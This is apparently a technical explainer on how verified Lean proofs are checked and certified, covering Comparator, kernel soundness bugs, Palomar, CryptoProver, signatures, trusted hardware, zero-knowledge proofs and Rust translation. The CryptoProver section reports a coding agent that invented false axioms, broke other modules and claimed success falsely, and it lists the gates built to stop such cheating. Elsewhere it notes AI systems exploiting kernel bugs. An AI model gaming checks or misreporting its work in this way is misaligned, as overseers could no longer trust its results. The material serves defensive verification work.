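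SafeVerify, an older tool by another developer, also compares a submission with a reference file. A January 2026 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) discussed Hanson's fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which SafeVerify accepted. Rute wrote later that month that Hanson's exploits did not affect Comparator.

The check takes little computing time for a record that people will use for months. In October 2025, Böving reported that checking a recent proof about an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on one processor core. Building and exporting took most of the running time, and the comparison, the axiom check and the kernel call took 176 lines of code.

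Twenty seconds is too slow for training AI systems by reinforcement learning, where developers check huge numbers of proofs and want answers in about a second. Rute argued that developers still need a fast checker that is hard to fool. Otherwise a model whose proofs fail in the kernel might learn to switch the kernel off.

Comparator also allows a challenge to leave definitions open, which is risky for program proofs. If the bank left `allowed` for the company to fill in, a function that refuses every refund would again satisfy the theorem. The documentation gives a mathematical example in which the submission is supposed to determine whether a conjecture is true or false, but only repeats the conjecture. The documentation therefore requires an additional reviewer, possibly a human, for every such challenge.

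### Comparator's assumptions and the second kernel

Comparator's guarantee holds only if six assumptions are true:

- The verifier controls or trusts the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build configuration.
- Nobody has already compiled the submission, or any other hostile file, in the same environment.
- The programs landrun and lean4export are available on the verifier's computer.
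- The sandbox works, and the submission does not escape from it.
- The Lean kernel is correct.
- The verifier does not run Comparator from a privileged account.

The second assumption is easy to break. If someone at the bank first runs an ordinary build to see whether the company's files compile, the build runs the company's code outside the sandbox, where it could change the challenge file. Comparator would then compare the submission with the wrong statement. The sandbox has also had problems, and the recommended command includes a setting that works around a known vulnerability in landrun.

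The verifier can weaken the fifth assumption by turning on NanoDa, a Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. According to the documentation, only Lean's own kernel or NanoDa then needs to be correct, so a false proof is accepted only if both kernels accept it. Speed is not an obstacle, since Hanson observed that NanoDa checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, almost twice as fast as Lean's own kernel.

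NanoDa does not remove the need for the other five assumptions. Both kernels also receive their input from the same exporter and implement the same logic, so an inconsistency in the logic would affect both. The manual lists the soundness of Lean's logic among the assumptions that remain even after a Comparator check.

In January 2026, Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs different kernels on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. By late February it had five kernels, three of them complete: Lean's own, NanoDa and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. According to slides from a June talk by Lean (2026), the reason for keeping several kernels is that a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

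The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* supplies a definition of the natural numbers with a false rule for step-by-step calculation, under which the calculation returns its starting value however many steps it takes. A correct kernel derives the right rule and rejects the file, but a kernel that compares the supplied rule with itself finds a match and accepts a proof of False. Writing such tests has already uncovered faults in NanoDa and lean4lean.

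The Arena also showed how closely the kernels depend on one another. Breitner noted that developers of outside kernels have little to use as a specification except the behaviour of Lean's official kernel. A developer who follows that behaviour closely may copy its mistakes.

### Palomar, a public registry of checked proofs

Terence Tao announced Palomar, a registry of mathematics verified in Lean, in August 2026. In *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, he described the recent surge in AI-generated proofs and the difficulty of telling whether a Lean project proves what its author claims. A reader has to confirm that the proofs pass the checker, that they contain no cheats such as extra axioms, and that the formal statements match the informal claims. The Lean FRO and the mathematics institute ICARM incubated the project. In a passage quoted by a Hacker News commenter, Tao compared Palomar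 to a preprint server whose entries are snapshots of GitHub projects, each fixed to a specific commit.

In Reservoir's *PalomarTemplate*, a starter project, the author puts the statements in `Challenge.lean` and connects them to the finished proofs in `Solution.lean`. The challenge can have at most 1,000 lines, so a person can read it. It may import only Lean's core and three named libraries, and Palomar prominently flags the use of two of them because they add to what a reader must trust. The proof can use any library that the project fixes to a Git commit.

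Palomar runs Comparator with two outside kernels, NanoDa and con-ron, and authors have no setting to turn them off. The checking tools come from the Lean version the project specifies, so the commit fixes the statement, the proof, the libraries and the checker, which covers most of the fields a proof record needs. Authors submit the full 40-character commit identifier, which is the length of a SHA-1 digest, so Git's collision risk applies here too.

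Each project also includes a file about its sources, its authors, its use of automation and how faithfully it represents the original mathematics. According to the template, a successful check shows only that the recorded solution proves the recorded statement with the permitted axioms. It does not show that the statement is faithful to its source, or that the result is new or important.

### CryptoProver and the rules that a prompt could not enforce

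A proof's author can cheat without intending to deceive anyone, as *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* found with CryptoProver. This system directs a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, to prove cryptographic code correct using Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language. Programmers write a contract for each function, stating what it requires of its inputs and guarantees about its result. Verus turns the contracts into logical questions for Z3, an automatic solver. No small kernel rechecks Z3's answers, so the trusted computing base includes both Verus and Z3.

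The main test used curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. The researchers replaced every proof in a verified copy with `admit()`, Verus's counterpart to `sorry`, which left 1,178 gaps. An early version of the system worked for 52.2 hours over 24 runs and cost $1,452. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the verification conditions.

The researchers then audited the whole library by hand. Eleven of the "proofs" rested on axioms that the agent had invented, and ten of those axioms were false for some inputs. One stated that any string of bytes was the correct compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs passed when Verus checked their own modules but broke proofs elsewhere. The agent had judged success by the output for each module, which showed neither problem.

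In this early version, a program enforced only the rule against changing the specification being proved, and the agent followed it in all 451 rounds. The rules against inventing axioms and breaking other modules appeared only in the prompt, and the agent broke both. The errors the researchers traced arose in long sessions. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all eleven properties for $45, so lack of ability was not the main cause.

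The researchers therefore added gates, programs that inspect each round of work and reject it if it breaks a rule. There are eight:

- One rejects any axiom that was not there at the start.
- One rejects any change to the specification.
- One runs Verus again on every file that the agent edited and on the surrounding module.
- One compares digests of the checking tools to make sure that the agent has not altered them.
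- One rejects commands that could recover the original proofs from Git's history.
- One requires the number of gaps to fall.
- One blocks edits to protected files.
- One blocks constructs that make Verus accept a claim without a proof.

For the main run, the researchers kept the contracts of the public functions and a trusted library, and the agent had to write the intermediate specifications and the proofs. It finished in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. Verus then reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors in a clean environment, and all 48 axioms came from the trusted library. Without the gates and the rest of the system, the same model stopped after 7.42 hours and $1,117.17 and reported that it had finished, although seven errors remained.

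The library's original developers had reported five months of work by three people. The researchers warn against comparing this directly with the 11.4 hours, which exclude the time people spent preparing the contracts, trusted library and task order. They also developed the gates on this same library, and a gate stops only the kind of cheating its designers anticipated.

The issuer of a record has to base the verdict on a check of the whole project against a fixed list of axioms, and should give no weight to the author's own report of success.

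### Kernel bugs in the summer of 2026

All of these procedures depend on the kernel. Such bugs are not peculiar to Lean. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a false statement, in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Lean had several within a few weeks. The Lean Language Reference describes them in its notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). The table lists the main ones:

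| Fixed in | What went wrong in the kernel | Did Comparator or NanoDa help? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | It accepted undefined variables inside certain definitions | Comparator was not affected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | It skipped a check on some arguments in nested data types | Comparator was affected; NanoDa lacked this bug but had another |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | It failed to recognise some types as propositions | Comparator was affected unless the verifier added an outside kernel |
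| 4.33.1, 21 August | It misclassified a type that it could not fully evaluate | NanoDa accepted the false proof too |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Whether it treated two terms as equal depended on earlier comparisons | NanoDa rejected the known exploits |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory on machines with at least 18 GB free | NanoDa was not affected |

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture used the Lean kernel bug of 28 July. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that this proof used no axioms, and a replay of the compiled file also succeeded. NanoDa had accepted the Collatz proof too. According to the release notes, that proof, by Ramana Kumar, exploited one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in NanoDa, which its developers had only just fixed. A second kernel with different bugs therefore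 adds safety only while nobody knows a bug in each, because an attacker can exploit both in one proof.

The type-misclassification bug that Lean fixed on 21 August is a clearer case of shared failure. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise, two equal proofs could contain 0 and 1, and 0 would equal 1. The kernel applied this restriction only to types it recognised as propositions. When it could not evaluate a type, it classified the type as a non-proposition and did not apply the restriction. NanoDa also accepted the resulting proof of False. The Lean developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it, which is a reason to use a third kernel.

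AI systems helped find several of these bugs. Patrick Hulin found the one in 4.32.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the faulty equality test after finding it with the company's internal models. Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura's comment on the July bug: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Reviewers can still catch a false proof by reading it. In the LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, one author points out that everyone who reviewed Kumar's proof, including the AI model Claude, could tell that it was not legitimate. He bets that within a year an incorrect proof of this kind will get past both AI and human reviewers. Another participant disputes this.

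### What a kernel bug does to earlier records

If the laboratory had checked the refund proof in June with Lean 4.31.0, its signature would still be valid after the discoveries of July and August, the digests would still match, and it would still be true that Lean 4.31.0 accepted those files. But the reader could no longer infer that the theorem holds. The proof might well be sound, since people and AI systems constructed the exploits deliberately and an honest author is unlikely to have stumbled on one. If the proof came from an unknown author or an unreviewed AI system, the old verdict would have lost most of its value until someone repeated the check.

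Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with a repaired kernel. They can use the checker's version in each record to find the affected proofs, but an advisory can list the wrong versions. Brossard listed versions up to 4.31.0 as affected and wrote on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix. According to Lean's notes, a stable release on 28 July, 4.32.2, contained the fix, which implies that 4.32.0 and 4.32.1 had the bug too. A bank that relied on the advisory alone would have missed records from those two versions. The bug is now also in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (Rapid7, *CVE-2026-72844*), so organisations can search for it by number.

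Repeating the check by rebuilding the source with a newer version of Lean can fail for harmless reasons, because new versions change how tactics behave. Version 4.33.0, for example, changed a default setting in a way that can stop `simp` from applying lemmas that worked before. If the laboratory kept the exported proof from the original check, it can replay that proof through the repaired kernel without running any tactics. The record should then include the digests of both the exported proof and `RefundProof.lean`. If the company withdraws its files and nobody kept a copy, no one can repeat the check.

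After a successful replay, the laboratory can issue a new record that names the repaired kernel. The bank also has to raise the minimum version that it accepts. A minimum of 4.32.2 was sensible at the end of July but out of date by 21 August, when 4.33.1 fixed further bugs.

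## Why should anyone believe that the check was run?

The bank in the refund example could rerun the laboratory's check because the company had handed over its files. Many companies will refuse to do so, because a refund rule can show a fraudster which claims nobody reviews, and a proof can reveal a program's design. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) explains that proofs about programs often rely on invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout a run, and that these invariants closely follow the program's design.

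A recipient without the files sees only the word "accepted" and needs another reason to believe that a checker produced it. A known party can sign the verdict, trusted hardware can report it, or the company can supply a zero-knowledge proof. Each reveals less than letting the recipient rerun the check, but adds something the recipient has to trust.

### Checking the proof on arrival

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives together with a proof that it is safe. Their recipient was an operating system that had to run machine code from users it did not trust. The method has four steps:

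1. The designer of the operating system publishes a safety policy. It contains logical rules, the conditions that the operating system guarantees when it calls the code, and a procedure that turns any piece of machine code into a formula. If the formula is true, the code is safe.
2. The code's author proves the formula and ships the code and the proof in one file.
3. The operating system computes the formula again from the code it received.
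4. It checks that the enclosed proof proves this formula, and only then runs the code.

The third step ties the proof to the code without a digest or a signature. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, a user's program may read the tag and data word in a table entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The sample program tests the tag before it writes, so its formula requires permission to write only when the tag is not zero, which the operating system guarantees. If someone deletes the test, the formula requires permission to write in every case. The operating system doesn't guarantee that, so no valid proof exists. Reordering a few instructions would also change a digest of the code, but it may leave the formula unchanged, and then the old proof still works.

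Their main experiment used packet filters, small programs that inspect each incoming network packet and decide whether an application wants it. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area and jump only forwards, which ensures that it finishes. On a 175 MHz computer, the checks took a few thousandths of a second at most:

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | File size with proof | Time to check |
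|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Generating a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no human help. After the check, the filters ran at full speed, about ten times faster than with the standard method, which interpreted each filter with safety checks along the way. For the TCP filter, the faster running made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic on the university network that Necula and Lee recorded. The guarantee covers only safety, so a filter that rejected every packet would pass.

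The recipient still has to trust the procedure that produces the formula. Appel (2001) noted in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that one implementation had 23,000 lines of C. A bug there could produce the wrong formula, and the checker would then accept a valid proof of it.

Appel's version of the method has no such procedure. The policy describes in logic what each machine instruction does to the computer's registers and memory, but leaves forbidden actions undescribed, so reading from a forbidden address, for example, leads to no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The author has to prove this from general logic and a few axioms of arithmetic, which is much harder, and has to include a proof of every typing rule the argument uses. Appel's description of a large part of the Sparc processor's instruction set took about 1,600 lines. *A Trustworthy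 Proof Checker*, a paper on a similar system, reports a trusted computing base of less than 2,700 lines.

For the refund rule, the equivalent is for the bank to run Comparator itself, so that it doesn't need to trust the laboratory. The obstacle is that every bank repeating the check needs the code and the proof. Computing time is rarely a problem, since a thousand banks each repeating a 20-second check would use about five and a half hours in total.

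### A signature from a known party

If the company shows its files only to the laboratory, the bank sees only the record and can verify the laboratory's signature on it in less than a millisecond. The signature shows who signed the record, but Kainan and Hershman point out that it doesn't show that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. Imamura makes the same point about third parties who certify a program's properties, since their credential proves that they signed but not that they inspected anything.

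To get from the signature to the theorem, the bank has to believe that:

- only the laboratory can use the key;
- the laboratory ran the checker on the files with the listed digests;
- nothing on its computer interfered with the run;
- the checker was sound.

When an employee signs "accepted", the signature is equally valid whether they glanced at the editor's blue check marks or ran Comparator with two kernels.

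A signature makes the laboratory accountable. A proof checker gives the same verdict on the same files every time, unless it runs out of time or memory. If the refund files become public and the check fails, the signed record is evidence against the laboratory that anyone can test by rerunning the check. By contrast, a human auditor who misjudged a program could call it a difference of opinion. The threat of exposure is weaker while the files stay secret, and after a false verdict the company and the laboratory would both want to keep them secret.

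The bank can ask for signatures from two laboratories, which protects it against one careless or dishonest signer but not against a fault in a checker that both use, such as Lean's kernel bug of July 2026.

Anyone who steals the key can sign new records and put any date on them, because `checkedOn` is only the signer's claim. Sigstore reduces this risk with short-lived keys, which it links to an identity the signer already has, such as an email account. The bank then also relies on the account provider, and on Sigstore's public log for evidence that the signature was made while the key was valid.

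### A report from trusted hardware

Imamura's attestable audit replaces the laboratory's word with a report from a trusted execution environment (TEE). The company sends four inputs to an auditing program that runs inside it:

- the source code, which stays private;
- the build configuration, which also stays private;
- the audit configuration, which is public and, for a formal proof, contains the goals and axioms;
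- an auxiliary input, which stays private and can be the proof itself.

The auditing program hashes the private inputs, runs the audit and puts together five values:

```
( digest of the source code,
  digest of the build configuration,
  digest of the auxiliary input,
  audit configuration,
  verdict )
```

It then hashes this tuple, and the hardware signs a report that contains the tuple's digest and the measurement of the auditing program. The company gives the tuple and the report to the bank, which carries out three checks:

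1. It verifies the report's signature with certificates from the hardware maker.
2. It hashes the tuple and compares the result with the digest in the report.
3. It works out the auditing program's measurement from the public release and compares that with the report.

The last check gives the bank reason to believe that the proof checker ran. Anyone can read the public program and confirm that it writes "accepted" only after the checker has accepted the proof. If the program were secret, the bank would know only that some program had written "accepted".

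The bank receives the refund function's digest but never sees the function or its proof. The function is simple enough to guess, and the bank could confirm a guess by hashing it, so the file needs random padding, such as a comment with a long random number.

Secrecy also makes the bank rely more on the specification. If the bank could read `Refund.lean`, it would notice a function that refused every refund. Without the source, it needs a second theorem to rule that out, for example that the function allows every refund up to 500. Each added theorem reveals more of the program's behaviour. Together, these two fix the function's answer for every unapproved refund, so the only secret left is how it treats approved ones.

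Imamura's prototype ran on Intel's SGX hardware. It took a Python script, checked its syntax and scanned it with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. The design also allows for a proof checker, but the prototype did not run one. The signed data contained the verdicts and the script's digest instead of all five values, and the prototype created reports but did not implement the recipient's side. Imamura gives no timings. The argument for a modest slowdown is that existing programs run almost unchanged inside a TEE, so the hardware slows them by a constant factor. That should hold for Lean too, but it has yet to be measured.

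The bank has to trust the hardware maker, the hardware's isolation and all the software in the auditing program, including the proof kernel. Attackers have extracted signing keys from such hardware, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the machine. When the maker withdraws trust from a vulnerable version, old reports fail verification, and the company has to repeat the audit on a repaired machine. The maker doesn't withdraw trust because of a bug in the proof kernel, so the bank has to set its own minimum version.

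### A zero-knowledge proof of acceptance

The company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show the bank, without a laboratory or special hardware, that it knows a proof the checker accepts for a given statement. Software translates the checker's work into a large set of equations, called constraints, and the company's secret proof supplies values that satisfy all of them. A cryptographic procedure uses these values to produce a short string that the bank can test. Nobody can feasibly produce a string that passes without knowing values that satisfy the constraints.

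Laufer and colleagues describe zkPi as the first system of this kind for Lean. A normal proof checker works out the reasoning steps that connect a proof with its statement. In zkPi, the company works them out beforehand and writes them all down, so the equations only have to check each step. Each step takes 1,638 constraints.

Creating a zero-knowledge proof on an 8-core machine took 23 seconds for the theorem that "a and b" is equivalent to "b and a", 25 minutes for the correctness of a function that removes duplicates from a list, and 49 minutes for the correctness of a sorting function. Each proof was 240 bytes long. Creating a proof first required generating keys for a chosen maximum size, which took five and a half hours for the sorting function. In some of these schemes, anyone who kept the random values used to generate the keys could forge proofs. Imamura lists this as a drawback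 because several parties have to generate the keys together to prevent it.

The way people write Lean proofs increases the number of constraints. Laufer and colleagues proved one small fact about yes-or-no values with `simp` and again without it. The proof took 4,060 steps and about 6.7 million constraints with `simp`, and 741 steps and about 1.2 million constraints without it. The refund proof also uses `simp`.

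With 64 GB of memory and 30 minutes per theorem, zkPi succeeded on 57.9% of 1,000 theorems from the standard library of Lean 3, the predecessor of today's Lean 4, and on 14.1% of 1,000 from Mathlib. More than half of the Mathlib sample ran out of memory. Another fifth used quotient types, a way of treating different values as equal, which zkPi does not support. It also does not support some kinds of data type, such as lists whose type includes their length. The statement, the axioms, the definitions of data types and upper limits on the size of the proof are public.

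Wang, Li and colleagues tried two other methods in *microLean and macroLean* (May 2026), a course project at MIT. For µLean, they wrote their own small proof language and a checker for it in Lurk, a programming language for zero-knowledge proofs. The proof language has only a few built-in data types, and they found it infeasible to translate real Lean proofs into it automatically. For macroLean, they took NanoDa, the independent Lean kernel written in Rust, and ran it almost unchanged in SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which executes an ordinary program and produces a proof that the execution was correct. This method covers all of Lean.

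The table shows results for the theorem that n + m = m + n for all whole numbers. macroLean first produces a large proof of correct execution that does not hide its input. An optional second stage turns that proof into a short zero-knowledge proof.

| Method | Time to create | Time to verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean itself, no cryptography | – | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| µLean | 67 s | 576 ms | 3.5 MB |
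| macroLean, without zero knowledge | 120 s | 135 ms | 5.6 MB |
| macroLean, with zero knowledge | 957 s | 276 ms | 4 KB |

Verifying the zero-knowledge proof took about a hundred times as long as checking the original proof in Lean, so for a theorem this small the only real benefit is secrecy. Most of the 16 minutes went into the second stage, which has a fixed size of 27.6 million constraints, so larger theorems would mainly lengthen the first stage. Lurk crashed on harder µLean proofs, and Wang and colleagues could not produce a zero-knowledge proof that the square root of 2 is irrational.

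Neither project produces what the bank needs for a hidden refund rule. In the example with duplicates, the statement is public and the function is part of the secret. A valid zero-knowledge proof then shows only that the sender knows some function that removes duplicates, without connecting that function to any program in use. Laufer and colleagues mainly have a different application in mind, where users already hold the program and only the proof is secret. macroLean publishes a SHA-256 digest of its input, but that input is the exported proof in a special format, so the digest can't match the one for `Refund.lean` in the laboratory's record. Publishing the digest also weakens the secrecy of a proof short enough to guess.

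A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that a program was run, but not that the program is correct. Wang and colleagues mention a case in which Google used one to show that it knew a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of cryptography. Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's program and created a valid proof that it knew an even faster algorithm, although it didn't. The same could happen with a proof kernel. NanoDa accepted the false Collatz disproof until its developers fixed the bug. A zero-knowledge proof that the faulty version accepted the disproof would have been valid, and because the disproof file would have been hidden, nobody else could have rechecked it with a better kernel.

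The phrase "verified in a zero-knowledge virtual machine" can also mean that a receipt exists for one run of a program. The open-source project *lean-tee*, for example, compiles a rule program written in Lean, runs it in SP1 and issues a receipt that this program gave this output for these inputs. For the refund rule, such a receipt would show that `allowed` returned "no" for one refund of 600, but not that anybody had proved the theorem for all refunds above 500. The project also has a demonstration mode that issues mock proofs, so a recipient has to check which mode produced a receipt.

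Both Lean systems are still research prototypes. In October 2026, Imamura judged general zero-knowledge systems impractical for software builds, long runs of automated testing and code reviews by AI models. Checking a finished proof takes much less computation than any of these, and Wang and colleagues expect graphics processors to speed up the slow stage. For now, trusted hardware is more practical for a company that wants to keep a real program's proof secret.

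### Showing only the favourable results

All the methods that hide the files let the company choose what to show. It can run many audits and present only the ones that went well, which Imamura calls selective disclosure. A verdict means that one audit with one configuration gave one result, and other audits may have failed.

A company could rerun a check and publish only a favorable result, but how much it gains depends on the kind of check. Suppose an AI code reviewer overlooks a serious flaw in one run out of twenty. A company that runs it twenty times on the same code has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.95^20, if the runs are independent). That signed report would be genuine but nearly worthless as evidence that the code is safe. Scanners such as Bandit give the same result each time, but the company can switch off the rules that its code breaks.

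People and AI systems usually fail many times before they find a proof, and those failures don't make a correct proof any less valid. The danger is that the company changes the check. It can weaken the theorem, as in the doctored files with 5000, or add an axiom. If Lean 4.33.1 rejects a proof, the company can look for an older version of Lean that accepts it.

### What a public log adds

A transparency log is a public list to which its operator can only add entries. The operator hashes the entries, joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one digest remains for the whole log. To show that a record is in a log of a billion entries, the operator supplies about 30 digests, or roughly one kilobyte. Anyone can combine them with the record's digest and compare the result with the digest of the log. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's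 entries in the same order.

Sigstore's log, Rekor, records signatures in this way. Imamura describes a code transparency service for confidential computing by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. It accepts signed claims about source releases, builds, policies, reviews and deployed programs, and returns a receipt for each. An audit certificate could be one of these claims. The service makes claims public and permanent, but it does not show how an issuer arrived at them.

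If the bank accepts only logged records, the laboratory can discover a stolen key by watching the log for entries under its name that it never made. The company can't backdate a record to before a rule change or delete a logged "rejected" record. These benefits depend on people reading the log and comparing its digest with one another, because a dishonest operator could show different lists to different readers.

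A log contains only what someone submits, however, and a company that wants to hide a failed audit will not submit it. Requiring every accepted record to be in the log guarantees only that the favourable ones are there. To expose failed audits, the auditing program would have to log each attempt before it starts and the result when it finishes. A developer could add this step to a program like Imamura's. The company couldn't remove it without changing the program's measurement, and anyone could see an attempt with no result. The company could still run an ordinary copy of the same tools in private, but it could not get a certificate from a lucky run.

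Logging also has drawbacks for the company. Competitors can see how often it runs audits, and the digest of an easily guessed rule stays public permanently.

### Requirements that the recipient sets

Imamura's own answer to selective disclosure is that recipients should prescribe the audit configurations they require, and not simply accept whatever verdicts a company presents. The audit configuration appears in full in the signed tuple, so the bank can compare it with its own. For the refund rule, the bank could demand:

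- its own copy of the statement, with the limit of 500;
- the axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, and no others;
- Lean 4.33.1 or later, with NanoDa as a second kernel.

The company can then no longer change the question, and failures under other configurations stop mattering. This solves most of the problem for formal proofs without a log, but it is not enough for an AI reviewer, because the company can repeat the prescribed audit until it passes. The bank could instead require an auditing program that performs twenty reviews in one session and reports all of them, or require the company to register its attempts.

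When each customer prescribes its own requirements, the company can no longer issue one certificate and show it to everybody. If fifty banks write slightly different statements, the company needs fifty proofs and fifty audits. An industry body could publish one statement for all of them, but its members would have to agree on what a safe refund rule is.

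## How does a proof about source code or a model reach the shipped program?

The bank can now fix which theorem the checker has to accept, but the theorem is about a Lean function that the company may never run. Suppose the company wrote its payment service in Rust, and its engineers rewrote the refund rule there. Two gaps then separate the proof from the program that pays customers. The model-to-source gap is between the Lean function and the Rust code, which could give different results for some refund. The source-to-binary gap is between the Rust code and the machine code compiled from it.

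A company that runs the Lean function itself has no model-to-source gap, because the model is the source, but it still depends on compilation. Lean translates the function into C, and a C compiler translates that into machine code. Irving's proof of False in October 2025 came from this route, since the kernel and the compiled code gave different results for one subtraction.

### Translating Rust into Lean

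The tools Charon and Aeneas generate the model from the Rust source, so engineers don't have to write it by hand. Charon translates the Rust compiler's internal form of a program into a simpler version, and Aeneas turns each function in that version into a Lean function. Aeneas relies on the rules the Rust compiler enforces about which part of a program may change which data, so the Lean code needs no description of memory.

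Suppose the refund rule also counts a fee:

```
fn allowed(amount: u64, fee: u64, approved: bool) -> bool {
    amount + fee <= 500 || approved
}
```

Slightly simplified, the translation looks like this:

```
def allowed (amount fee : U64) (approved : Bool) : Result Bool := do
  let total ← amount + fee
  ok (total ≤ 500 || approved)
```

The type `u64` holds whole numbers up to 2^64 − 1. A `Result` is either `ok` with a value, `fail` for a crash, or `div` for a run that never ends. If the sum exceeds that limit, the Lean function returns `fail`.

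A Rust program stops with an error on overflow only if overflow checks are switched on. Rust's release builds leave them off by default, so the sum wraps around. An amount of 2^64 − 1 and a fee of 2 add up to 1, and the shipped function allows the refund. The theorem "if the function returns an answer for an unapproved total above 500, the answer is no" is therefore true of the Lean translation but false of the release build. The engineers must either prove that the sum never overflows for the inputs the service accepts, or switch the checks on and specify that compiler setting in the record.

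*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports results from this method on production cryptography. Their company, Runtime Verification, worked mainly on Plonky3, the Rust toolkit behind the zero-knowledge virtual machine SP1. Their strongest result concerns a step called folding, which halves the size of a problem about a polynomial f. Any polynomial splits into an even and an odd part, f(x) = e(x²) + x·o(x²), so e(x²) is half the sum of f(x) and f(−x), and o(x²) is half their difference divided by x. Folding combines the two into e(x²) + β·o(x²), where β is a number called the challenge. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p.

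The theorem states that the Rust function computes exactly this value, as defined in ArkLib, a Lean library of cryptographic definitions, and that none of the function's 13 checked operations overflows. It requires every input to be less than p, and p² to be at most 2^64 − 1 so that the product of two remainders fits in 64 bits. The theorem does not apply when a caller passes an input of p or more, and the proof does not cover the callers.

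The function in that theorem, `fold_step`, is also not the one in Plonky3. The production function, `fold_matrix`, works for many kinds of number, and Aeneas cannot directly translate generic code of this sort. The team rewrote the mathematical core for 64-bit integers and translated that version. Klaus and colleagues call the two functions semantically equivalent but describe no proof of it. The link between them therefore rests on the engineers' judgement, and the digest of the file that contains `fold_step` does not match that of any file in Plonky3. Calls into outside libraries cause the same difficulty, because Charon has no access to their code. The method also doesn't cover Rust's `unsafe` blocks, in which programmers can bypass the compiler's memory rules.

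Hax, an alternative tool, translates Rust code annotated with contracts. Its Lean output was still under development in May 2026. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found Rust patterns for which Hax's output does not match Rust's behaviour, and they kept to simple functions with bounded loops. For its own work on SP1, the Ethereum Foundation lists the specifications and the tools that translate into Lean among the things a reader has to trust.

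The project's summaries illustrate why a record needs exact digests. A table in the report lists six theorems about a function that schedules the folding rounds, but the text explains that the AI prover Aleph had proved only two of them in the public Hax repository. The other four still had `sorry` in place of a proof. One of Aleph's two theorems bounds the result by the distance from a final height, but only for calls that omit an optional argument. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* also lists six theorems, with no `sorry`, but for the Aeneas version. The phrase "six theorems about round scheduling" fits both repositories, so a record needs a commit identifier to show which one it means.

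Some of this work would not meet the bank's requirements as it stood. The team aligned its libraries on Lean 4.26.0 and 4.28.0, which both contain the kernel bug that Lean fixed in July 2026. Its proof about 32-bit addition uses `bv_decide`, which relies on native evaluation and so depends on more than the three standard axioms. Replaying the proofs through a repaired kernel would address the bug, but the bank would have to decide separately whether to accept native evaluation.

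Production code is hard to translate partly because programmers write it for speed. Shipped code "rarely looks like the clean algorithm in a standard", according to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, because it contains bit manipulations, carefully shaped loops and instructions for particular processors. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) accompanies a public release of verified code, specifications and proofs for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The release covers SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. Verus, the tool behind CryptoProver, works directly on the Rust text without a separate Lean model, but it still has to translate the Rust into logical formulas.

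A record that covers translated code should have the Rust file as its subject and include the digests of Charon, Aeneas and the generated Lean file. The recipient can then rerun the translation and compare the output. This would catch a hand-edited Lean file but not an error in the translator, because the rerun would repeat the error.

### Testing the production code against a proved model

Amazon keeps Cedar's Lean model and its Rust implementation as two separate programs. The engineers proved theorems about the model and wrote the Rust code for speed. They connect the two by differential testing, in which a program generates random policies and requests, runs both the model and the Rust code on them, and reports any difference between the answers.

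Amazon's engineers reported in 2024 that they had found four bugs while writing the proofs and 21 more through differential testing and property-based testing, which checks a stated property on random inputs. A proof about the model cannot expose a mistake that exists only in the Rust code. Tests can, but they link the model to the code only for the inputs tested.

In October 2026, btc-verified, a Bitcoin project that uses the same method, reported 100,000 random runs without a disagreement. If the runs are independent and a fraction p of the generated inputs causes a disagreement, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^100,000. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in 100,000. So, with 95% confidence, fewer than 3 in 100,000 inputs from that generator cause a disagreement.

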